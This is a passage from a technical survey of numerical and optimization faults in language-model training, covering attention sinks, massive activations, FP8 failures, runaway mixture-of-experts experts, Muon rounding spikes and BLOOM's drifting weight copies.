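GProj makes each training step 4.7% longer, compared with 33% for an optimized FP32 version. The 4.7% figure is for texts of 4,096 tokens and would be higher for longer texts, where attention takes up more of each step.

An earlier method, key smoothing, subtracts the plain average of the keys before computing attention. It delayed the failure by about 3 billion tokens but did not prevent it. When a token attends almost entirely to one key, the leak is proportional to that key, so subtracting the average does not remove it.

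The runs with the forward repair and with GProj differ only in the backward pass, but the scores exploded in one and stayed small in the other. This is good evidence that gradient errors can make attention logits grow, and that the model or optimizer is not always at fault. Larger keys then increase the leak, so each problem makes the other worse.

### Where the two explanations overlap

Both studies found that errors in the rounded output distort δ, and that the error in δ pushes the query gradient along the average key k̄. In layer 11 of the FlashAttention-3 run, a formula for this effect accounted for all but about 2% of the observed error at 33.6 billion tokens. The output errors came from biased rounding of tied values in GPT-2 and from the merged scaling and subtraction in FlashAttention-3.

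The two studies also differ on whether correcting the output is enough. Qiu and Yao judged their fix by whether training remained stable, but the second study shows that stable training is not enough to confirm a fix. Their fix may still have been complete for their own model, because they describe running the backward pass in FP32, which would avoid the leak.

Qiu and Yao's fix did not work on the larger, 450-million-parameter model. When Chen, Dong and colleagues trained that model with Qiu and Yao's released code, the loss stalled near 2.3, and they stopped the run at 13.2 billion tokens. When the highest score, r, is tied, the fix subtracts 2r from the scores, so no exponential can exceed e⁻ʳ. Once r is above about 87, e⁻ʳ is too small for FP32 to store at full precision. Ties also become common at high scores, because above 128 BF16 can store only whole numbers. By 12.6 billion tokens,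 the output in the worst layers bore no relation to the correct output.

The GPT-2 study better explains how small errors build up, because it shows that the errors kept the same sign. Chen, Dong and colleagues show that gradient errors made the scores grow, but they don't explain why the errors pushed the scores up instead of scattering around zero.

The leak also occurs outside FlashAttention-3. On the same saved inputs, NVIDIA's cuDNN library and PyTorch's built-in fast attention code produced query gradients with errors about 2.2 times as large as the gradients themselves. Kimi K3 keeps the attention output in FP32 during training, but according to Chen, Dong and colleagues, this addresses only the error that enters through δ.

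Failing gradients may not be typical of BF16 runs, since the saved inputs came from a run that had already gone wrong. On inputs from the two healthy runs, FlashAttention-3's query-gradient error in layer 11 was only 12–13%. The 450-million-parameter model was also unusual in that each layer drew on the outputs of all earlier layers. It did not use query-key normalization, which would have limited the size of its keys.

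A separate test used ordinary transformers with 102 million parameters, also without query-key normalization. At a normal learning rate, the whole model's gradients stayed within 1% of an FP32 reference. At four times that rate, training became unstable, and the gradient norm reached 4,914 in one run. Recomputing attention's backward pass in FP32 gave a norm of 4,989, so rounding in that pass did not cause the large gradient.

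## Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks

In the FlashAttention-3 failure, attention had collapsed onto single positions. But successful language models also concentrate much of their attention on one token, and most contain some activations thousands of times larger than the rest. Neither pattern shows up in the loss as it forms during training.

### Three phenomena and their thresholds

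An outlier feature is a coordinate of the residual stream whose value is unusually large for many tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value at one coordinate of one token. An attention sink is a token with little content, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state qualified. They appeared only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break.

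Under the definition of Dettmers and colleagues (2022), a coordinate is an outlier feature if its size exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and for more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had ten such coordinates, none of which carried massive activations. In other models, outlier features and massive activations can share a coordinate. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B holds a massive activation at the first token and is also large for most other tokens.

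*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) tests for attention sinks by checking whether the first token receives more than 30% of a head's attention, averaged over the first 64 tokens. The sink ratio is the share of heads that pass such a test.

Massive activations are still common. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found them in 20 of 24 recent checkpoints. The largest values ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not meet the definition even though its largest value was 7,968, because that was only 573 times the median of 13.9 for the same token.

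### How a feed-forward layer creates a massive activation

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the feed-forward network of the second layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how. Like most current models, LLaMA2-7B uses a feed-forward design called SwiGLU, which computes two projections of its input, multiplies them entry by entry and projects the result back into the residual stream. One of the projections first passes through a smooth function, but for tokens with massive activations, this function changes almost nothing. Each output coordinate is then approximately:

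- Σ dᵢ(aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x)

Here x is the normalized input, aᵢ and bᵢ are matching rows of the two input matrices, and dᵢ is the weight that connects their product to the output coordinate. In the affected coordinates, some dᵢ are unusually large, and the matching aᵢ and bᵢ point in nearly the same direction. The sum is then approximately λ(s·x)², where λ is a large constant and s is a unit vector.

Squaring s·x makes the layer respond much more strongly to inputs that point along s. Ignoring learned factors, a normalized vector x with 4,096 entries has length 64. The value of (s·x)² is 1 on average when x points in a random direction and 64², or 4,096, when x points along s. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

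The first token's vector lines up with s almost regardless of which token it is. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention reduces to a fixed linear map, which turns the vector toward s. In all seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and line breaks behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

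The large value then stays in the residual stream. Later layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, until a layer near the end adds one of similar size and opposite sign. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), removing the residual connections mostly stopped massive activations from spreading to later layers, although they still formed in early ones.

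Details vary between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same abrupt start at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the learned factors of the normalization layer before the feed-forward network also amplified the first token.

### How normalization turns it into a sink

Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, two of which are 2,600 and −1,500, while the rest are about 0.2 in size. Its root mean square is about 47, so RMSNorm turns the two large entries into 55 and −32 and the rest into about 0.004. If a second token has 1,300 and −750 in the same coordinates, RMSNorm turns it into almost the same vector, even if its other small entries are different.

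The key matrix multiplies this near-constant vector, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text. An attention head can learn queries that align with that key. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary tokens mostly had negative attention scores, while tokens with massive activations had slightly positive ones. If the sink scores 1 and fifty other tokens each score −4, softmax gives the sink 75% of the attention.

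The sink's value vector is usually small, so a head that attends to the sink copies little. The little it copies is almost identical for every token and so acts like a constant bias term.

### Why training produces them

Softmax makes a sink useful to an attention head. The head's attention shares must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token has useful information to copy. Attending to a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this idea by giving each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The model performed as well as it did without them, and its massive activations disappeared.

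Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that attention heads need a way to switch off depending on the input. When they multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's vector, the sink ratio fell from 46% to about 6%, but gates with fixed learned values left it above 40%. Sinks also depend on training with short texts. When the loss counted only predictions from position 1,024 onward, the sink ratio fell to 13%.

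This does not explain why the activations become so large, since normalization makes a vector's length almost irrelevant in the forward pass. Chen, Lin and Yao therefore looked at the backward pass. If later token t gives the sink a share aₜ of its attention, and gₜ is the gradient with respect to the head's output at t, the gradient with respect to the sink's value vector is:

- Σ aₜgₜ

If 2,000 tokens each give the sink half their attention and have the same gradient, the sink receives 1,000 times the gradient of one token. In the models measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Because RMSNorm passes back smaller gradients for larger inputs, a very large activation reduces this excess.

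To test the explanation, they trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by r/(r + C), where r is the vector's squared length and C is a learned constant. Sinks have short value vectors, so V-scale passes little gradient back through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token fell from 40 to 5.6 times the average. Massive activations shrank substantially, but the sinks remained.

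V-scale also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, but a control that changed only the backward pass suppressed massive activations too. This is strong evidence that concentrated gradients help produce massive activations, at least in Llama-like models with up to one billion parameters.

Neither explanation accounts for why the large values collect in single coordinates. Rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave a transformer's function almost unchanged, so little in the architecture favors individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues (2023) ruled out normalization and rounding as causes and attributed the pattern to Adam, which scales each gradient entry separately.

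In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) measured how strongly the gradient pushed the weights behind the large coordinates in Pythia 410M to grow. The raw push was about 0.0001, far too weak to offset a weight decay of 0.01, but after Adam divided it by √v, it exceeded the decay.

If Adam causes the outliers, another optimizer should produce fewer of them. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens with a method that uses Muon and is designed to prevent extreme coordinates. Storing this model in 4 bits degraded it much less than a comparison model trained with Adam. But the method also changed the normalization and the embeddings, so it is unclear how much Muon itself contributed.

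### Removing one and keeping another

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the run with one change at a time. They found that massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately.

| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
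| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 onward | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

They conclude that the two phenomena usually occur together because of how standard transformers use normalization, and that developers can suppress either one without making the model worse.

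Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue instead that the model needs outliers to rescale its other activations. A huge value in one coordinate raises the root mean square, so RMSNorm shrinks all the other coordinates. The model can use this to control how strongly a token's remaining content reaches the next layer. In support, they found that RMSNorm's learned factors for outlier coordinates were often tiny, such as 0.006 where the average was 1, so the outliers themselves contribute little after normalization.

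They also capped the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model during training. Training diverged early with a cap of 100, and with a cap of 1,000 the loss spiked often and finished 0.006 higher. After they added gates to the attention heads, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, apparently because the gates had replaced most of the outliers' function.

The two groups' results differ most on DynamicTanh, which replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate cannot shrink the others. DynamicTanh slightly improved perplexity in the table above, but in the experiments by Qiu, Huang and colleagues it diverged at the usual learning rate, and its best run had a loss 0.26 above the baseline, or about 30% higher perplexity.

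The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues normally used a peak rate of 0.0043, and their plain DynamicTanh model only converged at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for the runs in the table. Outliers may therefore matter mainly for stability at high learning rates, but neither group tested this directly.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested another possible cause, that the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula split it into a stream that layers could overwrite and a protected one that the output layer read. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the massive activation still formed inside the protected stream. This rules out the double role as the cause. Vemula also takes it as a sign that the activation has a function, but the result does not show which one.

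One explanation of attention sinks may not cover every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studied sinks in models with learned query biases and absolute position embeddings, and concluded that different architectures form sinks in different ways.

Outlier features can also remain after attention sinks and massive activations weaken or disappear. In Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, Qiu, Huang and colleagues found weaker sinks and no prominent massive activations. The largest value was only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 was still larger than the others for all tokens. Adding a gate after each normalization layer reduced such outliers. In their 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, the added gates lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951.

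Measurements of the same model family can conflict. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that massive activations disappear in GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI with a learned sink built into its attention, but Chen, Tian and colleagues measured an activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, about 7,000 times the median for that token. The groups used different inputs, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged over layers in their main comparison, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

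### The life cycle of a massive activation

McClendon and colleagues followed massive activations through training in a model with 51 million parameters and in public Pythia checkpoints. Activations in small models often don't reach the usual thresholds for counting as massive, so they tracked the largest coordinate at the sink token instead.

Which coordinate becomes the largest depends on the random seed. In the small model, it was coordinate 207 with one seed and 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seed had no coordinate in common among their top three. In Pythia 410M, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the top three at about step 4,000 of 143,000. A monitor therefore has to find the relevant coordinates again in each run, but it can do so near the start.

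Weight decay controls how large the activations become. When McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, the median activation kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal, decreasing rate. The massive activation itself was noisier and only leveled off at the constant rate.

In separate runs, stronger weight decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a lower value. The peak height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the weight decay, so quadrupling λ roughly halved it. The equilibrium norm of scale-invariant weights, given earlier, depends on λ in the same way. Without weight decay, the small model's massive activation did not peak within the run, which fits the value of 12,275 in the table.

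The decline after the peak has a different cause. At λ = 0.1, the norm of the weights that write to the coordinate rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell, so a monitor that read only these weights would have shown growth. The activation per unit of weight norm dropped from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues did not establish why.

The usual ratio of the largest activation to the median can mislead in the same way, because it rises whenever the median shrinks proportionally faster than the maximum. If the largest activation falls from 50 to 40 while the median falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 250 to 400. In layer 5 of the small model, the ratio climbed throughout training to about 400, although the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. The maximum and the median should therefore be recorded separately.

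The sink token's root mean square is also useful, because gradient damping depends on it. In the small model, removing the massive activation lowered the root mean square by only about 5%, since many other coordinates were also large. A few coordinates can come to dominate later in training. In Pythia 410M, the three largest coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training.

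These coordinates are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered the share of attention going to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. A test that removes one coordinate at a time would underestimate how much the model depends on them. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates survive and others collapse.

Longer training can raise or lower a model's largest activation. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that the largest activation in Ling-mini, an open mixture-of-experts model, grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848. A rise or fall in this value is therefore not a reliable sign of trouble.

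### Whether they are a fault

Trained models depend heavily on massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity became too large to compute. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts left accuracy at 69%, so the model's accuracy depends on these values being present but not on how they vary between texts.

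Models with fewer softmax attention layers also depend on massive activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that mix softmax attention with linear attention. The first token's activations peaked just before each softmax attention layer. Setting their four largest coordinates to zero at those points lowered average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4% across six models, with the largest drops on retrieval tasks.

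These experiments show that a finished model has come to rely on the values, but not that this reliance was necessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 3.5 trillion tokens with a gate on the attention output. The gate depends on the current token and is often close to zero, so it can turn off a head without a sink. The models had no attention sinks, and gating improved their performance. In hybrid models, Su, Sun and colleagues found that such gates made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them.

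Chen, Lin and Yao likewise found that a 1-billion-parameter model with V-scale performed about as well as the baseline on standard tests. It was better at retrieving one of several facts from a 1,024-token text, with 73.9% accuracy against the baseline's 68.0%, but results on harder tasks with a single fact were mixed. Shi and colleagues weakened the influence of massive activations in a trained Qwen3-4B model without removing them, which raised its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 53.8% to 54.3%.

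Sinks may even accompany good training. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, poor learning rates, a β₂ of 0.999 and training without weight decay all lowered the sink ratio, while more training text raised it to 63%. They suggest using the ratio as an indicator of healthy optimization. But it can be misleading, since in one of their runs, holding the learning rate constant raised the ratio from 46% to 57% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

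Large outliers cause the clearest harm in low-precision arithmetic, where they make a trained model harder to compress and can disrupt 8-bit training.

### Late failures in 8-bit training

FP8 formats use 8 bits per number and speed up matrix multiplication. One common version stores values up to 448, and its smallest positive value is about 0.002. Training code usually scales the values in a matrix so that the largest fits. If the largest is 44,800, the code divides everything by 100, and values below about 0.1 become zero. A single outlier can therefore erase much of the information in the smaller values.

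Fishman and colleagues described the best-known failure of this kind in 2024. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained normally in FP8 for about 200 billion tokens before outliers made it unstable, so shorter tests would have missed the problem. They traced the outliers to SwiGLU, where the two input weight vectors of some hidden units gradually came to point in the same direction, so multiplying their outputs amounted to squaring. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later found the same alignment in finished models. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that other gated feed-forward designs and normalization at the start of each layer also amplify outliers.

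A similar delay occurred in the training of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model. Its developers switched the 8-billion-parameter version to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training became 26% faster, and the loss immediately rose by only about 0.01. The run then looked stable for 300 billion tokens before the loss rose substantially and the gradient norm became more erratic. The developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and finished training without FP8.

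*Apertus* does not establish that outliers caused this failure. In separate work, the developers rearranged the normalization layers of other models, which greatly reduced large outliers and made FP8 training more stable. This result supports the outlier explanation, but the new arrangement could also have stabilized training in other ways.

Liang, Shao and colleagues (*TWEO*, 2025) targeted the outliers more directly by adding a penalty on extreme activations to the training loss. The largest activations fell from more than 10,000 to less than 20. In their tests, standard FP8 training collapsed, while FP8 training with the penalty performed about as well as BF16 training and processed 36% more text in the same time. They argue that the outliers come from aligned weights and not from the training text, which agrees with the SwiGLU explanation.

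*A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that FP8 and BF16 runs had almost indistinguishable training and validation losses, and benchmark scores typically within one or two points of each other. But the loss in the Apertus run also looked normal for 300 billion tokens, so a close match early in training does not rule out a later failure.

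## Dead and runaway experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a fault can be confined to one expert out of hundreds. Most tokens never pass through that expert, so the fault barely affects the loss. *Step 3.5 Flash*, the report on a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes experts that die, experts that grow without limit, and sudden spikes caused by the arithmetic of the Muon optimizer.

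Each of the model's 42 mixture-of-experts layers has 288 routed experts and one shared expert. The router sends each token to eight of the routed experts, and the shared expert processes every token. Experts that receive more tokens learn faster, so the router tends to choose them even more often. To counteract this with load balancing, some developers add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven loads. StepFun relied mainly on adding a bias to each expert's score. The bias rises when the expert receives too few tokens and falls when it receives too many. Both methods equalize the number of tokens per expert, but they don't control what an expert does with its tokens.

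### Experts that die while their token counts look healthy

An expert that receives almost no tokens gets almost no gradient and stops learning. Developers call such an expert dead and can detect it from token counts. StepFun found that experts can also die while their token counts stay steady. In these experts, activations shrink toward zero and weight norms stagnate or decay. The loss can stay nearly the same when one expert stops contributing, because with balanced loads each expert handles only about 3% of tokens, and seven other routed experts and the shared expert also process each of those tokens.

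*Step 3.5 Flash* identifies two influences. The first is the balance between the shared expert and the routed experts. Small models may learn this balance, but larger ones do so less reliably, and a poor balance can suppress the routed experts' contribution, so StepFun recommends an explicit scaling factor. The second is load balancing within each micro-batch, the small part of a batch that the hardware processes at once. If a micro-batch is mostly code, equal loads force code onto every expert, which makes it harder for them to specialize. StepFun prefers to balance loads over the whole batch or through the bias.

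To catch dying experts, StepFun compares the smallest activation norm in a layer with the median. Here is a made-up layer with five experts:

| Time | Expert output norms | Min-to-median | Max-to-median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Later | 0.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 40 | 0.1 | 40 |

The median stays at 1.0, while the two ratios show the dying expert and the growing one. An average would be much less sensitive to the dying expert. If 287 experts have a norm of 1 and another falls from 1 to 0, the average drops by only 0.3%.

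*Motif 3* also warns that an expert can keep receiving tokens while its contribution vanishes. Its developers monitored the norm of each expert's output matrix, which they could compute without running data through the model. They considered a ratio of the smallest norm to the median above 0.8 healthy, and a sharp fall below 0.5 a sign that an expert may be dying. For token counts, the thresholds were 0.7 and 0.3. These are rules of thumb from one model. Neither developer reports how many experts died this way or how much quality the model lost, so the evidence for this fault is weaker than for runaway experts.

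### Experts that grow without limit

As the experts in StepFun's model specialized during the main phase of training, the outputs of a few experts in the deeper layers, often just one or two per layer, began to grow rapidly, while the median expert remained stable. In layer 38, the largest and median output norms were both normal, but in layer 45, the last, the largest norm exploded. The training loss was almost the same as in runs where StepFun limited the growth.

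To find the cause, StepFun looked for the tokens that triggered the largest activations. Punctuation and special tokens produced large values, mainly in the earlier layers, but these did not grow rapidly and StepFun did not treat them as a fault. The runaway experts responded to the first token of certain very common word pairs.

Suppose token B almost always follows a common token A. If the layer has many small experts, one of them can specialize in this pair without violating the load balance. It can then predict B almost alone by adding a vector so long that it swamps the contributions of all other layers. Let u be the direction of the expert's output, c its length, and r the sum of everything else in the residual stream. As c grows, the final normalization gives:

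- RMSNorm(cu + r) → RMSNorm(u)

If u and r are perpendicular and c equals the length of r, the expert supplies half of the squared length of the final vector. It supplies 99% when c is ten times the length of r, and 99.99% when c is a hundred times the length. While B is the right prediction, a longer output raises B's probability slightly, so the gradient still pushes the output to grow. But the gain soon becomes tiny, which helps explain why the loss curve does not show the growth.

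StepFun tested whether a runaway expert makes the prediction alone. The router holds one vector per expert and tends to send each expert the tokens whose vectors align with the expert's. When StepFun fed a runaway expert its router vector and read a prediction directly from the output, the predicted distribution matched both the real text and the whole network's predictions.

### How SwiGLU and Muon speed up the growth

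An expert's output can still be large when weight decay keeps its weights small, because SwiGLU multiplies two branches entry by entry. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, each branch has 1,280 entries. If both branches have length 10, spread evenly across their entries, each entry is about 0.28, each product is about 0.078, and the vector of products has length 2.8. If the whole length of both branches is in the same entry, the vector of products has length 100, about 36 times as long.

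StepFun found that the branches of runaway experts were not longer than those of normal experts. However, the length of their product was close to the product of their lengths, which is possible only if both branches concentrate on the same few entries. Tracking the length of each branch separately would therefore miss the problem. This alignment resembles the one that produces massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, described earlier.

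The third proposed cause is the Muon optimizer. StepFun argues that an expert devoted to one word pair has low-rank gradients that keep pointing in the same direction, because its inputs are similar and it has a single target. The effects of these gradients add up over many steps, while noise in other directions mostly cancels. As the expert's output grows, the final normalization shrinks its gradients. Under Adam, the updates would eventually weaken as the gradients became small relative to ε. Muon discards the gradient's size, so the expert's weights keep receiving full-sized updates.

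Of these causes, StepFun measured the word pairs and the SwiGLU alignment, but inferred Muon's role from how the optimizer works, without a matching run under Adam. The alignment also appears in LLaMA2-7B, which Meta trained with AdamW, so it does not require Muon.

### Clipping the weights or the activations

StepFun tested weight clipping and activation clipping as remedies. Weight clipping works like Kimi K2's QK-Clip. If the longest output of an expert matrix exceeds a threshold, it scales down the whole matrix to bring that output back to the threshold. Activation clipping caps individual activations inside the expert at a limit, just before the output matrix. Weight clipping only delayed the explosion in layer 45, while activation clipping kept the largest norms bounded in all layers. StepFun reports that activation clipping had negligible side effects because normal activations rarely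 reach the limit.

The comparison was not quite even, because StepFun clipped the weights offline in a saved checkpoint and then continued training, whereas activation clipping applied throughout. QK-Clip, which can act after every step, kept attention logits bounded. Clipping the expert weights repeatedly might therefore have worked better, although it would not have removed the alignment that lets branches of normal length produce a huge product.

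It is also unclear whether the unclipped model would have failed. Its loss matched that of the clipped versions, so the experiment shows that the loss does not reveal the growth, but it doesn't show that the growth does damage. StepFun feared numerical overflow and later instability, which is reasonable given the late FP8 failures described earlier. StepFun's final run succeeded, but there was no unclipped run of the same length to compare it with.

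### What happened in other models

The closest test of an unchecked run is a preliminary run described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex. The outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers grew rapidly, and the loss spiked sharply. Smaller models did not have the problem, but it reappeared in a model with fewer layers and the original width and number of experts per token. The developers could therefore test remedies with less compute.

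Two changes to the router did not help, although one improved benchmark scores and the developers kept it. Applying z-loss to the entries of the layer outputs, instead of to the output logits, did work. As with logits, the penalty acts directly only on large positive values. It limited the outputs and prevented the loss spike without lowering benchmark scores.

This is good evidence that growing expert outputs can lead to a loss spike, because the penalty acts directly on those outputs. But the Yandex developers tracked the norm of the layer outputs, so their result does not show whether one or two experts were responsible. The learning rate in their final run, 0.00082, was also more than three times StepFun's peak rate, which may have made failure more likely.

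*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar link in models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Loss spikes consistently came with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make the outliers worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The developers adopted two measures:

1. **Anticipatory Routing** uses the current weights for the computation at each step, but chooses the experts with weights from some steps earlier. A change in the network can then no longer alter the routing immediately. It adds about 20% to the training time while active, so the system turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later turns it off again.
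2. **SwiGLU clamping** limits one branch to values between −10 and 10 and caps the input to the other branch at 10. No product can then exceed about 100. The developers used it throughout the training of both models.

They report that both measures improved stability without hurting performance, but leave open why. The success of Anticipatory Routing suggests that feedback between the router and the experts contributes to the spikes. Yandex's failed router changes are consistent with this, because they altered the balance between experts rather than the timing of routing decisions.

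NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives weaker evidence from a 550-billion-parameter model whose loss diverged after about 16 trillion tokens. Residual stream norms in the early layers had started rising at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at about 11 trillion. By 12 trillion, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received about 12 times the average load, up from 4.8 times early in training. In the median layer, this ratio stayed near 1.2, so a summary across layers could have hidden the imbalance.

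Unlike with StepFun's dead experts, the routing statistics showed a problem here. But NVIDIA could not determine the cause of the divergence and describes the imbalance only as correlated with instability. The norms also began rising shortly before a separate failure near 8 trillion tokens, which NVIDIA traced to reduced precision in the output layer's gradients. Lowering the learning rate from a checkpoint at about 15 trillion tokens mitigated the second divergence, but this doesn't show whether the experts caused it.

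*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports another correlation, between massive activations and severe loss spikes, in a 560-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Training included a penalty on extreme values in the final layer's output, a form of z-loss that uses absolute values and so catches negative outliers too. In a small test model with poorly chosen settings, the penalty steadied the last layer's norm without worsening the training loss. The report also describes monitoring the similarity between the router's vectors for different experts to detect a different fault, excessive load balancing.

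These accounts confirm that large outputs in mixture-of-experts layers often accompany instability. But most of the evidence that one or two experts can grow enormously while the loss stays the same still comes from StepFun's measurements.

### Disagreement over clipping

StepFun and DeepSeek found that clipping did little or no harm, but Yandex tested a hard limit inside SwiGLU and rejected it after benchmark scores fell. The results may differ because the companies set different limits, since a limit that normal activations seldom reach should do little harm. No gradient passes through a clipped value, so that value no longer helps train the input matrices.

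*Motif 3* avoids hard clipping for this reason, and because large activations may be useful for rescaling, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue. Its developers left the activations unchanged and added a penalty for each output y of a feed-forward layer:

- w · mean(max(|y| − τ, 0)²)

The threshold τ was 128 in most layers and 1,024 in the last. Where it was 128, an output of 120 added no penalty, while an output of 138 added 100 to the sum before averaging. Isolated extreme values disappeared, but the growth spread over more channels and the overall size of the outputs continued to rise. A max-to-median ratio can miss this growth because it stays constant when all the experts grow together, so the absolute size needs monitoring as well.

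Changing the architecture may make clipping unnecessary. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a gating change called GR substantially reduced the largest values in the residual stream at every depth measured. With GR, the model trained stably using Muon and no QK-Clip or SwiGLU clipping, and its loss after 276 billion tokens was 0.026 lower than without GR.

### Loss spikes from Muon's arithmetic

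StepFun's third fault came from the optimizer. Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications, called a Newton–Schulz iteration. The simplest version changes each singular value s as follows:

- s ← 1.5s − 0.5s³

A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and approaches 1. But a value above √5, or about 2.24, grows in magnitude at every step. An iteration that normally corrects small differences can therefore also magnify a large error.

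*Step 3.5 Flash* used a faster variant called Polar Express, with six iterations in BF16. Polar Express lowered the loss slightly but occasionally caused sharp spikes from which the run did not recover. The spikes were not repeatable, and resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them. In simulations, StepFun found that rounding errors in BF16 additions could, in rare cases, build up into extreme values during the iterations.

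The developers switched only this calculation to FP16, whose rounding errors are about an eighth as large as BF16's, and the spikes did not return. Together with the simulations, this result makes rounding a plausible cause, although a rare, random fault can also fail to recur by chance.

The problem does not seem to affect Muon in general. *DeepSeek-V4* found its Newton–Schulz iterations stable in BF16, and *Motif 3* also ran its iterations in BF16. Polar Express may be more sensitive to rounding than the versions those developers used, but none of them compared the variants directly.

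## Hardware and software faults that leave the loss curve normal

Some abnormal weights come from a programming error or a defective processor rather than from anything the network learned. Either fault can alter the weights from the first steps of a run while the loss falls as usual.

### How copies of BLOOM's weights drifted apart

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The research collaboration BigScience (2022) began training it on March 11, 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs. A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so the developers used tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU in a group a slice of every large weight matrix. The normalization layers hold less than 1% of the weights, so slicing them would save little memory. Each GPU instead keeps a full copy, and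 the copies should stay identical.

BLOOM's copied weights diverged because of an error in gradient clipping. The clipping code must count each copied weight only once when it computes the overall gradient norm, but it must include every copy when it scales the gradients. According to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the training library DeepSpeed left out the duplicates while scaling, so only the first GPU in each group clipped the gradients of the copied layers. For example, if the limit is 1 and the norm is 4, the first GPU reduces a gradient of 0.2 to 0.05, while the others still use 0.2. Adam cancels a constant difference in scale, but clipping acts only at some steps and by varying amounts, so the copies drift apart.

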